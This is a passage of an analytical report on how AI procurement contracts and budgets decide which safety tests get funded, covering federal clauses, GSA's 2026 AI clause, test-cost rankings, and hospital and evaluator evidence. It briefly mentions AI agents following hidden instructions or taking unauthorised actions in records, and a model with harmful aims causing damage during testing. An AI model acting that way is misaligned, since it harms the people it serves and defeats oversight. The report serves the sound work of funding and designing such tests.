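These clauses exist because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, and the early warning gives them time to decide what to do. The clauses cover other work too, but testing is more likely to be left undone because it usually comes last. A buyer can reduce this risk by funding the tests separately or scheduling some of them earlier. Contracts often include standard clauses without printing their text, so the reader has to search for the clause numbers as well as the words.

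Cost-reimbursement contracts are common in custom development, but federal rules bar them for commercial products. But a fixed-price contract isn't always fully funded. A memo by Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, sets out contract rules for the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. It includes a clause for fixed-price contracts with incremental funding. The clause covers "severable" services, meaning those that can be divided by period, as a yearly AI subscription usually can.

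### Optional tests

An optional test appears in the contract with a description and often a price, but the supplier runs it only if the buyer orders it later and pays extra. Signs of an optional test include the words "option", "if ordered" or "available on request" beside it, and a line in the price schedule that isn't included in the total.

An option is useful when the buyer doesn't yet know how it will use the system. The benefits agency might start with an agent that only answers questions and secure a price for R5 in case it later lets the agent change records. Without the option, the agency would have to negotiate that price when the supplier knew the agency had little choice.

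Readers of the contract may see a detailed test and assume that somebody will do it. Options also expire, and the person who negotiated one may have left by then. Comparing the acceptance date with the deadline for ordering the test reveals the worst cases. If the buyer must accept the system in March but can order the test until June, the contract allows the system to go live untested. A safer contract makes passing the optional test a condition of the new use, so the agent can't change records until it has passed R5.

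### A right to test that nobody has to use

Contracts often permit the buyer to test, with wording such as "may" or "reserves the right". This permission is valuable because a supplier's ordinary terms may forbid customers to attack its system, even for research. It also lets the buyer test without warning and focus on whatever has started to look risky.

Buyers have another reason to avoid a duty to test. If the agency promised to test for hidden instructions and missed one, the supplier might blame the agency for the resulting leak. The standard federal inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, 52.246-2, guards against this by giving the government a right to test but no obligation to do so for the contractor's benefit, unless the contract provides otherwise.

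The agency's right to test doesn't give any official a budget or a deadline for testing. It may reduce testing if the supplier assumes that the agency will check and the agency takes the supplier's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The agency can keep its protection against the supplier and still require its own staff to test, by assigning the test to a named official with a budget for it.

### "Reasonable efforts" instead of a pass mark

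R1 requires the agent to answer at least 95% of questions correctly. If the contract instead requires the supplier to "use reasonable efforts to ensure accurate answers", a test score of 90% doesn't establish a breach. The agency would have to show that a reasonable supplier would have done more, using evidence of what this supplier did and what others usually do. Lawyers argue over whether "best", "reasonable" and "commercially reasonable" efforts differ, but none of these phrases sets a minimum accuracy.

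Suppliers have fair reasons to want such wording. A company that builds on another developer's model can't control everything the model does, and it might not bid if it had to guarantee perfect behaviour.

The wording also weakens the case for testing, because a bad result gives the buyer less to act on. An efforts standard makes sense for how a system is built, which the buyer can't easily measure, but much less for its installed behaviour, where the parties can agree on a score.

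### Audits at the buyer's expense

Suppliers sometimes agree to audits only if the buyer gives notice, audits at most once a year and pays all the costs, including the time of the supplier's staff. This is understandable, because a supplier with 500 customers cannot host a free audit for each of them, and a charge discourages requests made without much reason.

When the buyer has to pay for an audit, the cost falls on the party that knows least about where the defects are. If an auditor costs $40,000 and the supplier bills another $20,000 for staff time, an agency that has seen no sign of trouble will find it easy to wait another year, and it is unlikely to see any while nobody is testing. Some contracts require the supplier to refund the cost if the audit finds a serious breach. That helps, but the buyer still has to find the money first and doesn't get it back if the audit finds no serious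 breach.

Federal practice divides testing costs more evenly. Under clause 52.246-2, the contractor provides reasonable facilities and help without charge when the government tests on the contractor's premises, while the government normally pays for tests it carries out elsewhere. If the government rejects the goods and has to test again, it may charge the contractor for the additional cost. The GSA rules in Koses's memo also offer some protection against open-ended fees, because they make a term in a seller's standard agreement unenforceable if it would commit the government to future payments that break the law on spending.

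### The seller's own test records

A buyer may accept the seller's report or certificate as proof that a system meets the requirements, which avoids duplicate tests. If a developer has already run a model on a 10,000-question benchmark, a thousand customers would each gain little by repeating it, and the developer can spread the cost of the test over all of them.

Federal rules have long allowed a similar arrangement, in which a contractor ships goods with a signed certificate of conformance instead of having them inspected at the factory. The government keeps its right to inspect them later. Under the rules, this is suitable when a defect would cause only small losses, or when the contractor's record suggests that its goods will be acceptable and that it would replace bad ones without dispute. Neither condition fits a new AI agent well if its errors could make people lose their benefits.

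The records may also cover only the developer's model, not the system the agency has installed. The agency should at least check which model version and settings were tested, when, and how many attempts failed before the recorded pass. Phrases such as "existing documentation" and "supplier's attestation" often mark terms that rely on such records.

Automatic acceptance can have the same effect. If the contract treats the system as accepted unless the agency objects within ten days, and the agency's red-teaming doesn't finish until week four, the agency will have accepted the system on the supplier's word.

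### The default in US federal contracts

Unless a contract has special terms, US federal rules make the seller responsible for most of the testing. For smaller purchases, contracting officers use the Federal Acquisition Regulation's short inspection clause, 52.246-1. It makes the contractor responsible for all the inspections and tests needed to show that its supplies or services conform to the contract. The contractor may hire someone else to do them, and it recovers the cost through its price.

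This default is stronger than many negotiated terms, but it covers only what the contract requires, so a property that nobody wrote down needs no test. It also lets the contractor decide how much testing is enough. A supplier might claim that 50 clean runs show that its agent takes no unauthorised actions, and nothing in the clause would contradict that.

The regulation limits the government's reliance on the contractor's tests. A contracting officer must not rely on them after determining that the government needs to test before delivery, or needs to judge the contractor's internal processes. In making that decision the officer considers:

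- the nature of the purchase and its intended use;
- the losses that defects could cause;
- how likely the contractor is to correct defective work without a dispute;
- the cost of detailed government inspection.

For the benefits agent, the first two factors favour a government test because wrong advice could cost claimants money they need. The third also favours one, because a supplier can correct the agent but cannot easily find everyone it misled. Only the cost, $180,000 for one round of R1 to R5, weighs against one. Still, a busy officer may never make the determination.

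Larger contracts for supplies use 52.246-2, which requires the contractor to maintain an inspection system acceptable to the government, deliver only goods that have passed inspection and keep the records. This gives the government more to examine, but even a good inspection system can omit an important test.

For commercial products, the regulation requires the government to rely on the seller's existing quality assurance instead of doing its own testing before delivery, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect during production. The standard commercial clause, 52.212-4, lets the government test what the seller delivers and demand repair, replacement or a repeat of the service at no extra charge. After acceptance, the government must use these rights within a reasonable time of when it discovered or should have discovered the defect, and before the item changes substantially for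 any reason other than the defect. An AI supplier might argue that its monthly update was such a change.

The lighter rules make sense for printers because thousands of earlier customers have found the faults, and special government tests would raise the price or drive sellers away. The rules fit an AI agent less well because its instructions, tools and data may be unique to one agency.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14275 began an overhaul of the regulation, and agencies have been adopting new text through "deviations", which take effect before formal rulemaking. The inspection rules described above predate the overhaul, so a drafter needs to check them against the deviation text that applies to the purchase. GSA does not seem to have made its own changes to the commercial inspection terms. The July 2026 text in Koses's memo replaces the commercial clause's paragraphs on payment dates,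 conflicting terms and unauthorised commitments, but not its inspection paragraph. GSA's two clauses for inspection at the seller's site cover commercial products but exclude commercial services, which are likely to include AI sold as an online subscription.

The same text sets the order of precedence when parts of a GSA commercial contract conflict. The schedule of supplies and services comes first, the seller's standard agreement, with any unenforceable terms removed, comes third, and the specification comes eighth and last. If the agency puts its pass marks in the specification and the seller's agreement disclaims any particular level of accuracy, the disclaimer may override them. The agency should put its tests and pass marks in the schedule instead.

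### Three versions of GSA's AI clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is a good example because it mentions safety assessments directly and went through three versions in 2026. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general and would have overridden the seller's commercial terms. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* calls this a departure from about a decade of efforts to match commercial terms. The June draft covered large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots), and its title referred to safeguarding data within them. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) interprets the new title as a shift away from regulating the AI system itself.

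GSA issued the third version on 28 September. It applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Like the overhaul, it is a deviation, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessments | Government may run automated tests at any time; contractor provides the tools | Government may test without notice | Government may run automated assessments, including for safety |
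| Secrecy of test methods | Government need not disclose them | Government discloses them only if it cites the results for adverse action | Not reported |
| Accuracy standard | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor must ensure truthful and neutral output | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Same as March | At any time |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Under a new heading, "Change Notification" | Within 7 days |
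| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June tests and liability cap in detail. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives the new June heading. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the September terms on assessment, suspension and liability.

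The June rule on secrecy was a reasonable compromise. Secrecy keeps suppliers from training for the test, but a supplier that faces a penalty needs to know what its system did wrong. *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (Will, MeriTalk and Legal 500, 2026) does not mention whether GSA kept the rule, so a supplier should check the final wording.

### Does the clause make anyone run a safety test?

The broadest testing provision in the March draft reserves the government's right to assess the system for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. No official has to use that right, and the draft sets no minimum number of tests, no budget and no pass mark.

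The contractor's one firm duty in those tests is to provide tools and interfaces that let the government run its benchmarks automatically. This is a useful requirement because it makes testing cheaper for the government. But while automated benchmarks could handle R1's questions if the answers were easy to mark, they couldn't replace R4's skilled testers.

Another provision comes closer to a duty to test. The contractor must make "commercial efforts" to have improvement processes that include "regular evaluation of system outputs (excluding Data Outputs) against verified factual sources". "Data Outputs" is the draft's term for what the system generates under the contract. The exclusion presumably protects government data from the contractor's staff, since the draft restricts their access to it elsewhere. But it also leaves the answers that the agency's users receive out of the contractor's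 regular evaluation. Comparing outputs with factual sources also wouldn't show whether an AI agent had changed a record without permission.

The draft's documentation rules don't fill the gap. On request, the contractor must provide "existing commercial documentation" about matters such as performance, known limitations and its methods of testing for bias. A contractor that has never tested for hidden instructions has no documentation of such tests to provide, and this provision doesn't require it to create any.

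The March draft also made it harder to add a real test. It let the parties to an individual order supplement or revise the sections on data rights, privacy, data portability and changes to the system, but it didn't list the section on evaluation among them. An agency could still have written a separate test into its order, but it would have had to make sure the test didn't conflict with the clause.

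The March text therefore does not require anyone to run or fund a test of the system's safety in use. The September clause keeps the government's right to assess the model, but the accounts by Will, Legal 500 and MeriTalk describe no duty on either side to run or pay for such a test. The many other duties they describe mostly concern data, subcontractors and reporting.

Some of those reporting duties depend on someone looking for problems. The September clause gives the contractor 72 hours to report a material violation after it gains actual knowledge of one, so a contractor that tests often will have more to report than one that doesn't. In March, the seven-day period for giving notice of weaker safeguards likewise ran from the day the contractor identified the change.

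The September clause does make some testing easier. According to MeriTalk, a system that works through intermediate steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, including through a software interface. The benefits agency could use those summaries to review R5's runs. But the clause doesn't require an account of the model's internal reasoning, and a summary could leave out the step that matters, so the agency would need to check a sample against its own system's logs.

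According to Legal 500, the clause also lets a contractor demonstrate due diligence on its subcontractors with their own attestations and existing material, such as certifications or audits under FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating security reviews, but FedRAMP checks security controls, and a secure service can still give a claimant wrong advice.

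### What the changes mean for a buyer

Under the first two drafts, a supplier could have argued that it had resolved the performance issue and that the suspension should end. The wider power of suspension now lets an agency stop using the model without proving a fault. This protects the agency quickly in an emergency, but it also means that suspension doesn't have to depend on any test result. An agency can suspend a good system without stating a reason, or keep using a bad one.

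The agency needs notice of changes so it can retest. Legal 500 lists notice as due 30 days before a material change, such as replacing the model. That could be enough time to repeat R1 and R2 if the agency can try the new model beforehand. In March, GSA had wanted contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide overlapping access for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. When the model's provider retires it, the September deadline for notice is five business days after the provider's notice, and the contractor must use best efforts to provide access to the successor.

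The notice of weaker safeguards can arrive up to a week after the change. If the benefits agent handles 100,000 conversations a year, it would handle about 1,900 in that week. The agency would learn of the problem in time to protect later claimants, but it would need a retest or a review of old conversations to find out what had happened to claimants served that week.

For a $2 million order like the benefits agency's, the 25% liability cap is $500,000. The cap applies to decommissioning costs, the expense of removing the system after the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failure. It therefore limits one of the costs that might have persuaded a supplier to test more. The agency would need other terms to cover harm to claimants.

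According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only when the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It doesn't apply when the contractor uses the model only for internal work or when the model is incidental to the product. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agents and document tools among the covered products. The clause would cover the benefits agent, but it may not give an agency the right to test a minor AI feature in other software.

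### Why industry objected and what GSA changed

The narrower scope addresses one of the main complaints about the March draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the federal government, wanted the draft to exclude AI that plays only an incidental or supporting part in a contractor's work. It also suggested adding the clause to individual orders in which the government is explicitly buying AI.

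It was harder to settle who in the supply chain should carry the duties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the June requirements would have applied to developers and operators who had signed no contract with the government. BSA, a software industry group, argued that companies providing a language model as a service probably couldn't comply unless they had custom-built the system for the government. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the June duties unworkable for developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also asked for a phased start.

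Those objections are strong against rules about how a model was trained, since a supplier that rents access to the model may have no say in its training. They are weaker against tests of behaviour, because a supplier can test its installed agent without knowing how the model inside it was trained. For most of the benefits agency's requirements, testing the installed agent is also more useful. In September, GSA tied subcontractors' duties to their handling of government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for in the summer.

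Liability also drew objections. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft already required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, wanted a defined period for the fix. With one, the supplier would have time to make repairs, and the agency could require a retest before the period ended.

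The most public dispute was over the "unbiased AI principles", which required truthful and politically neutral answers. They originated in a 2025 executive order, and the White House memorandum M-26-04 tells agencies how to apply them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that they were among the major issues for companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

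GSA replaced the list of principles with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. According to Will, though, contractors must still supply on request their methods of testing for the principles that the clause no longer lists. The government can also still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports evaluating models for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. Her complaint is a good reason to require a written pass mark, because a supplier can't prepare for a test whose standard depends on which official reads the answers.

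A GSA spokesperson said the revisions were meant to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify duties and make the clause more commercially workable. They achieved those aims on the whole. The revisions also dropped a neutrality standard that no agreed test could show had been met. That was an improvement, but the accuracy standard that replaced it has no pass mark either.

### Caps and optional tests in published AI contracts

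Nobody appears to have published a contract for buying an AI system that contains either a test budget cap or an optional safety test. GSA's March draft contains neither. It clearly shows two of the other terms, the right to test without a duty to do so and the efforts standard, but it is a standard clause rather than one negotiated for a particular purchase.

Caps and options may not be rare, despite the lack of examples, because public agencies often publish a contract's value, dates and purpose but keep the price schedule, where both terms would normally appear, confidential. The British notices for the AI Security Institute's cyber tests follow this pattern, and those contracts pay for building tests, not for an AI system that needs testing. An agency could publish the test schedule from its own AI contracts with the supplier's prices blacked out. The names, hours and dates of the tests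 would be enough for outsiders to see which safety requirements had a scheduled test.

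## Predicting which safety properties go untested when money is short

### The benefits agency with $100,000

Suppose the benefits agency's contract caps spending on tests at $100,000 a year. The six tests in its verification table cost $260,000, so the agency has to leave some out.

An official who wants to verify as many requirements as possible will fund the cheapest tests first. R1 (accurate advice) and R2 (refusing harmful requests) cost $10,000 each, and R3 (equal error rates across groups) costs $40,000. The remaining $40,000 is too little for R4 (resisting hidden instructions), R5 (no unauthorised actions) or R6 (repeating R1 and R2 after updates). The agency could truthfully report that it had tested half of its requirements. But those three tests cover only what the agent writes before its first update, so the agency would not know how the agent behaves under attack or what it does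 inside the case system.

The official could instead rank the tests by the expected harm each prevents, which is again the product of the first three columns below. All the figures are invented, and R5's are the same as those used earlier.

| | Chance of a defect | Chance the test finds it | Harm | Expected harm prevented | Cost of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10% | 90% | $300,000 | $27,000 | $10,000 |
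| R2 | 5% | 80% | $250,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| R3 | 20% | 75% | $800,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| R4 | 15% | 50% | $1.2 million | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| R5 | 10% | 80% | $2 million | $160,000 | $60,000 |
| R6 | 20% | 80% | $300,000 | $48,000 | $80,000 |

R5 and R3 prevent the most expected harm and together cost exactly $100,000. They would prevent $280,000 of expected harm, compared with $157,000 for R1, R2 and R3. Without R1, the agency would still learn the advice agent's overall error rate, because R3's reviewers check 4,400 answers, though each check is quicker.

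Funding tests in order of harm prevented per dollar can give a worse result. R3 prevents $3.00 of harm per dollar, R1 $2.70 and R5 $2.67. An official who followed that order would fund R3 and R1, find that R5 no longer fitted under the cap, and end up with R1, R2 and R3 again. With only six tests, the agency can easily compare every combination within the cap.

The agency could also buy a smaller test of R5. After paying for R1, R2 and R3, it could spend the remaining $40,000 on a copy of the case system and 266 runs instead of 600. If the defect shows up at a steady rate, the smaller test would find it about half the time instead of 80%. This plan would prevent about $259,000 of expected harm, nearly as much as R3 and the full R5, and would provide some evidence on four requirements.

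The cap limits how much testing the agency can buy, and the ranking determines which tests it buys. An agency that funds the cheapest tests first needs a cap of $180,000 to be sure of funding R5 in full, because R4 costs the same and might be funded before it. If the agency ranks by expected harm, a cap of $60,000 is enough.

The ranking still depends on guesses. If the agency thought a successful hidden instruction would cause $2.2 million of harm instead of $1.2 million, R4 would displace R5. The ranking also depends on who does it, since a supplier may count only the harm it bears itself. Claimants rarely learn that another group got better answers, so the supplier might bear only 5% of the harm in R3. The test would then be worth $6,000 to the supplier but cost $40,000.

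### Rewards for what is easy to measure

A cap can also affect how the supplier builds the system, because the supplier may know which requirements the agency will test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a similar problem for a worker with several tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

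In the model, the worker divides effort between tasks, and the cost to the worker rises with the total. The employer benefits from every task but has only imperfect measures of some of them, and none of others. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. Raising the bonus increases effort on the measured task but may take effort away from the rest. When there are two tasks and the employer can't measure the second, a bonus for the first is worthwhile only if

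*B*₁ > *d* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, and *d* is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is smaller, but the condition stays the same.

Suppose the benefits agency offers a bonus for a high score on R2. An extra hour of the supplier's work on refusals is worth $200 to the agency, and an extra hour on hidden instructions is worth $300. If each hour on refusals takes half an hour away from hidden instructions, the agency loses $150, so a small bonus still makes sense. If it takes away 48 minutes, the agency loses $240, so it would do better to offer no bonus. When work on one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be larger.

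Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract has no bonus in the extreme case where the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the worker can shift effort freely between tasks. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work.

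A few cheap tests could therefore be worse for the benefits agency than none. If the agency ties payment to R1, R2 and R3 alone, the supplier may neglect hidden instructions more than it would have for a flat price.

### How well the model fits AI suppliers

The model's main version assumes that effort moves freely between tasks and that more work on one makes work on the others more costly. These assumptions fit a supplier with a small safety team and a fixed release date fairly well. But a large developer can hire more people, and some safety work serves several requirements at once. For example, blocking the agent from changing bank details helps it pass R5 and also limits what a hidden instruction can achieve.

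The model also includes tasks that are impossible to measure. R4 and R5 can be measured for $60,000 each and go unmeasured only because of the cap, so the agency can solve the problem by paying for the tests. A school can't do that if no good test of curiosity exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another solution, which is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A supplier could similarly assign the work on hidden instructions to a team whose bonuses don't depend on R1, R2 or R3.

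The argument for flat pay assumes that workers will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. Many teachers probably will. A company may have engineers who care about safety and a reputation to protect, but it could still cut back on all its safety work if buyers paid a flat price and ran no tests. The warning about neglected tasks therefore applies to AI suppliers better than the advice to pay a flat price does.

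Holmstrom and Milgrom say risk aversion isn't essential to their argument, because similar results follow when the full value of the work is hard to observe. The argument can therefore apply even to a large company that has little reason to fear losing one bonus.

A harder problem is that the model has only one employer. A developer with thousands of customers won't reorganise its safety work around one agency's tests, though it might for a public benchmark that many buyers consult. The supplier that sets up the benefits agent has more reason to care about the agency's tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's supporting evidence comes from businesses such as electronics sales and fast food, so the effect the model predicts for AI suppliers is plausible but has not been measured.

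### Hospitals check accuracy more often than bias

Some of the best figures on which properties buyers check come from US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey that covered about 1,700 hospitals using predictive AI in 2023 and 1,600 in 2024. Predictive AI estimates, for example, a patient's risk of returning to hospital.

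| Hospitals that checked most or all of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |

Counting hospitals that checked at least some of their models, the 2024 figures rise to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias.

Cost could explain the difference, since a bias check, like R3, needs many more cases than an accuracy check. But a small hospital may have only 50 patients from a particular minority, in which case it could not measure the error rate for those patients precisely from its own records, whatever its budget.

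*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey with a slightly different group of 1,752 hospitals. It counted how many of three practices each hospital applied to most or all of its models, which were checking accuracy, checking bias and monitoring the models after installation. About 47% of hospitals did all three, 33% did none and 21% did one or two. If hospitals dropped one check at a time as money ran short, more of them should have done one or two. The pattern looks more like a divide between hospitals equipped to check their models and hospitals that aren't.

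Money may help explain that divide. According to Healthcare Dive, an earlier study in the journal *Health Affairs* found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to check both accuracy and bias, but so were hospitals that built their own models or belonged to a larger health system. A summary from the University of Minnesota, where the study's lead author works, mentions technical expertise alongside financial resources. Rich hospitals usually have both, so the survey can't separate their effects.

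Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias. Only about 3% reported no accuracy check and about 5% reported no bias check, so poor record-keeping may account for part of the apparent gap.

The figures also predate a rapid rise in hospitals' use of generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. About a third had a chatbot for patients, much like the clinic's assistant described at the start. The study measured which tools hospitals used and who made them, but not whether anyone had checked them.

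### In New York, the law chooses the property

New York City's Local Law 144 prioritizes testing for bias. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission an independent bias audit before using software to screen people for jobs or promotion. They must publish a summary and repeat the audit every year while they use the software. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that the audits check for unequal results by race or ethnicity and by sex, and that penalties start at $500.

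The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Software that picked people at random from a large pool would score close to 1 for every group, so a good result gives no evidence that the software identifies suitable candidates. The law doesn't require anyone to test that, or to compare results by age or disability. Even an employer with plenty of money for testing could leave these properties untested, because the law doesn't mention them.

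Even for the properties it names, the law may not produce many audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen published audits in the law's first six months, and says that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. This count doesn't measure how many employers broke the law, since some may not have used such software. Still, an employer worried only about the first fine would have little reason to pay more than $500 for an audit, but later fines are higher.

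The test itself may be faulty. For software that gives each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores and so cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose an employer scores 100 men and 100 women and interviews the top 20. If 50 people from each group score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1, yet all 20 interviews could go to men. A bigger audit budget wouldn't help, because the auditor would still calculate the same misleading ratio.

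*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino analysed audits done under the law while building software to help employers comply with it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they discuss difficulties including unreliable data and the choice of demographic groups. Their company, Eticas, has a commercial interest in such audits, but their criticism is credible because these difficulties make its product harder to build.

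### What gets in the way of tests in federal purchases

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what federal agencies find difficult about buying AI. GAO examined 13 purchases by four agencies, along with 44 related contracts and agreements, and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all federal purchases.

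Officials at all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI systems before and after signing a contract. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because the systems are so varied and complex. All five agencies were also short of experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, officials buying a system to help decide claims struggled to choose criteria for comparing suppliers because they had too little technical expertise.

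The clearest case of a missing test comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). To meet its deadlines, FEMA bought a planning system through an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one. Officials said the existing terms prevented them from requiring the supplier to do further testing after the award. A larger testing budget wouldn't have changed this, because FEMA used that contract to save time.

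GAO groups the agencies' difficulties into six areas. None is a shortage of money for tests, though one covers the price of AI and its overall cost. Army officials said that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure needed to support it later. Those buyers could easily forget the cost of retests too. The Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to analyse intelligence, tested early and cheaply by giving several suppliers small contracts and trying their products before committing to larger purchases.

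Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for gaps in the Pentagon's written guidance on buying software. They imagined two purchases, an AI system that recommends military targets and an ordinary program that plans flights, and followed each through the planning stage. They rated the guidance on the AI system as explicit, partial or absent for each of five topics.

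Only testing had explicit guidance. The guidance was partial for data, for cybersecurity and tracing each release, for management after delivery, and for human oversight. In particular, it didn't fully specify how to detect a decline in the model's performance or when to retrain it. These gaps suggest that retests like R6 are more likely to be omitted than a test before delivery.

Even the good result for testing depends on officials finding the most useful advice, which is in supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office. An official who overlooks them may test an AI system as if it were ordinary software with predictable outputs. Lugo and Davis studied policy, not purchases or budgets, and one of them made all the judgements. Their findings are useful for prediction because they show where an official would lack instructions, but they don't prove that anyone skipped a test.

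### The smaller test office at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of military systems in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of new systems.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw the cut as a sign that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster without the rigorous checks it had used since the 1980s. Commenting on four contracts for commercial AI models, she said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the timescales seemed to allow. She accepted that some experimental projects may not need such checks, but argued that these contracts did because the Pentagon intended the models for national security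 work.

Both accounts are possible, because a large office can do redundant work and an office with half the staff can miss dangerous faults. Comparing test plans for similar systems before and after the cut would help show which is right, but neither the official reason nor Khlaaf's criticism identifies an AI test that the office dropped. If it did drop some, tests like R4 and R5 are likely candidates, because they need realistic settings and skilled people. The Pentagon was also pressing for faster adoption at the time, so even a clear fall in testing might not be due to the loss of staff.

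### Evaluators with too little time and access

Outside evaluators of the most capable models lack time as well as the deeper access that Brundage and colleagues found to be rare. In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that they had much less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers also often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

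A developer's usage limits can weaken a test however much money the evaluator has. Suppose an evaluator plans 600 runs, but the limits allow only 100 a day for three days. If none of the 300 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, rather than the 0.5% that 600 runs without a failure would have given. Such limits can weaken long trials even more, because a setting that takes two weeks to build is no use in a three-day window. Evaluators will probably use benchmarks they already have instead.

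Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers because developers grant access voluntarily. He attributes the short test periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. This is convincing for the first two, because the developer decides both. Dependence could also discourage evaluators from choosing tests that might embarrass the developer, although Chan gives no example.

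A benchmark can also be expensive because of the materials it needs. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, so a shortage of money could prevent this test.

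Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could already cause damage during training or internal testing, so evaluators should start earlier than they usually do. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, supports his argument. A developer that pays only for tests just before release will have no outside evidence about training or internal testing, even if its budget is large.

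These accounts come from a few people who would benefit from more access and funding, and Axios doesn't report how common the problems are. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators may have reduced these problems for those four.

### Telling a shortage of money from other causes

A verification table doesn't show why a requirement went untested, but the solution depends on the reason. One way to find the reason is to ask whether the requirement would be tested if the test budget doubled.

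| Why the test is missing | Example | Would more money help? |
|---|---|---|
| It costs too much | A hacking benchmark that needs unpublished software flaws | Yes |
| No valid test exists | A ratio that misses bias among the highest scores | Only by funding research into a better test |
| The developer limits access | Three days on a shared connection | Not unless the developer agrees |
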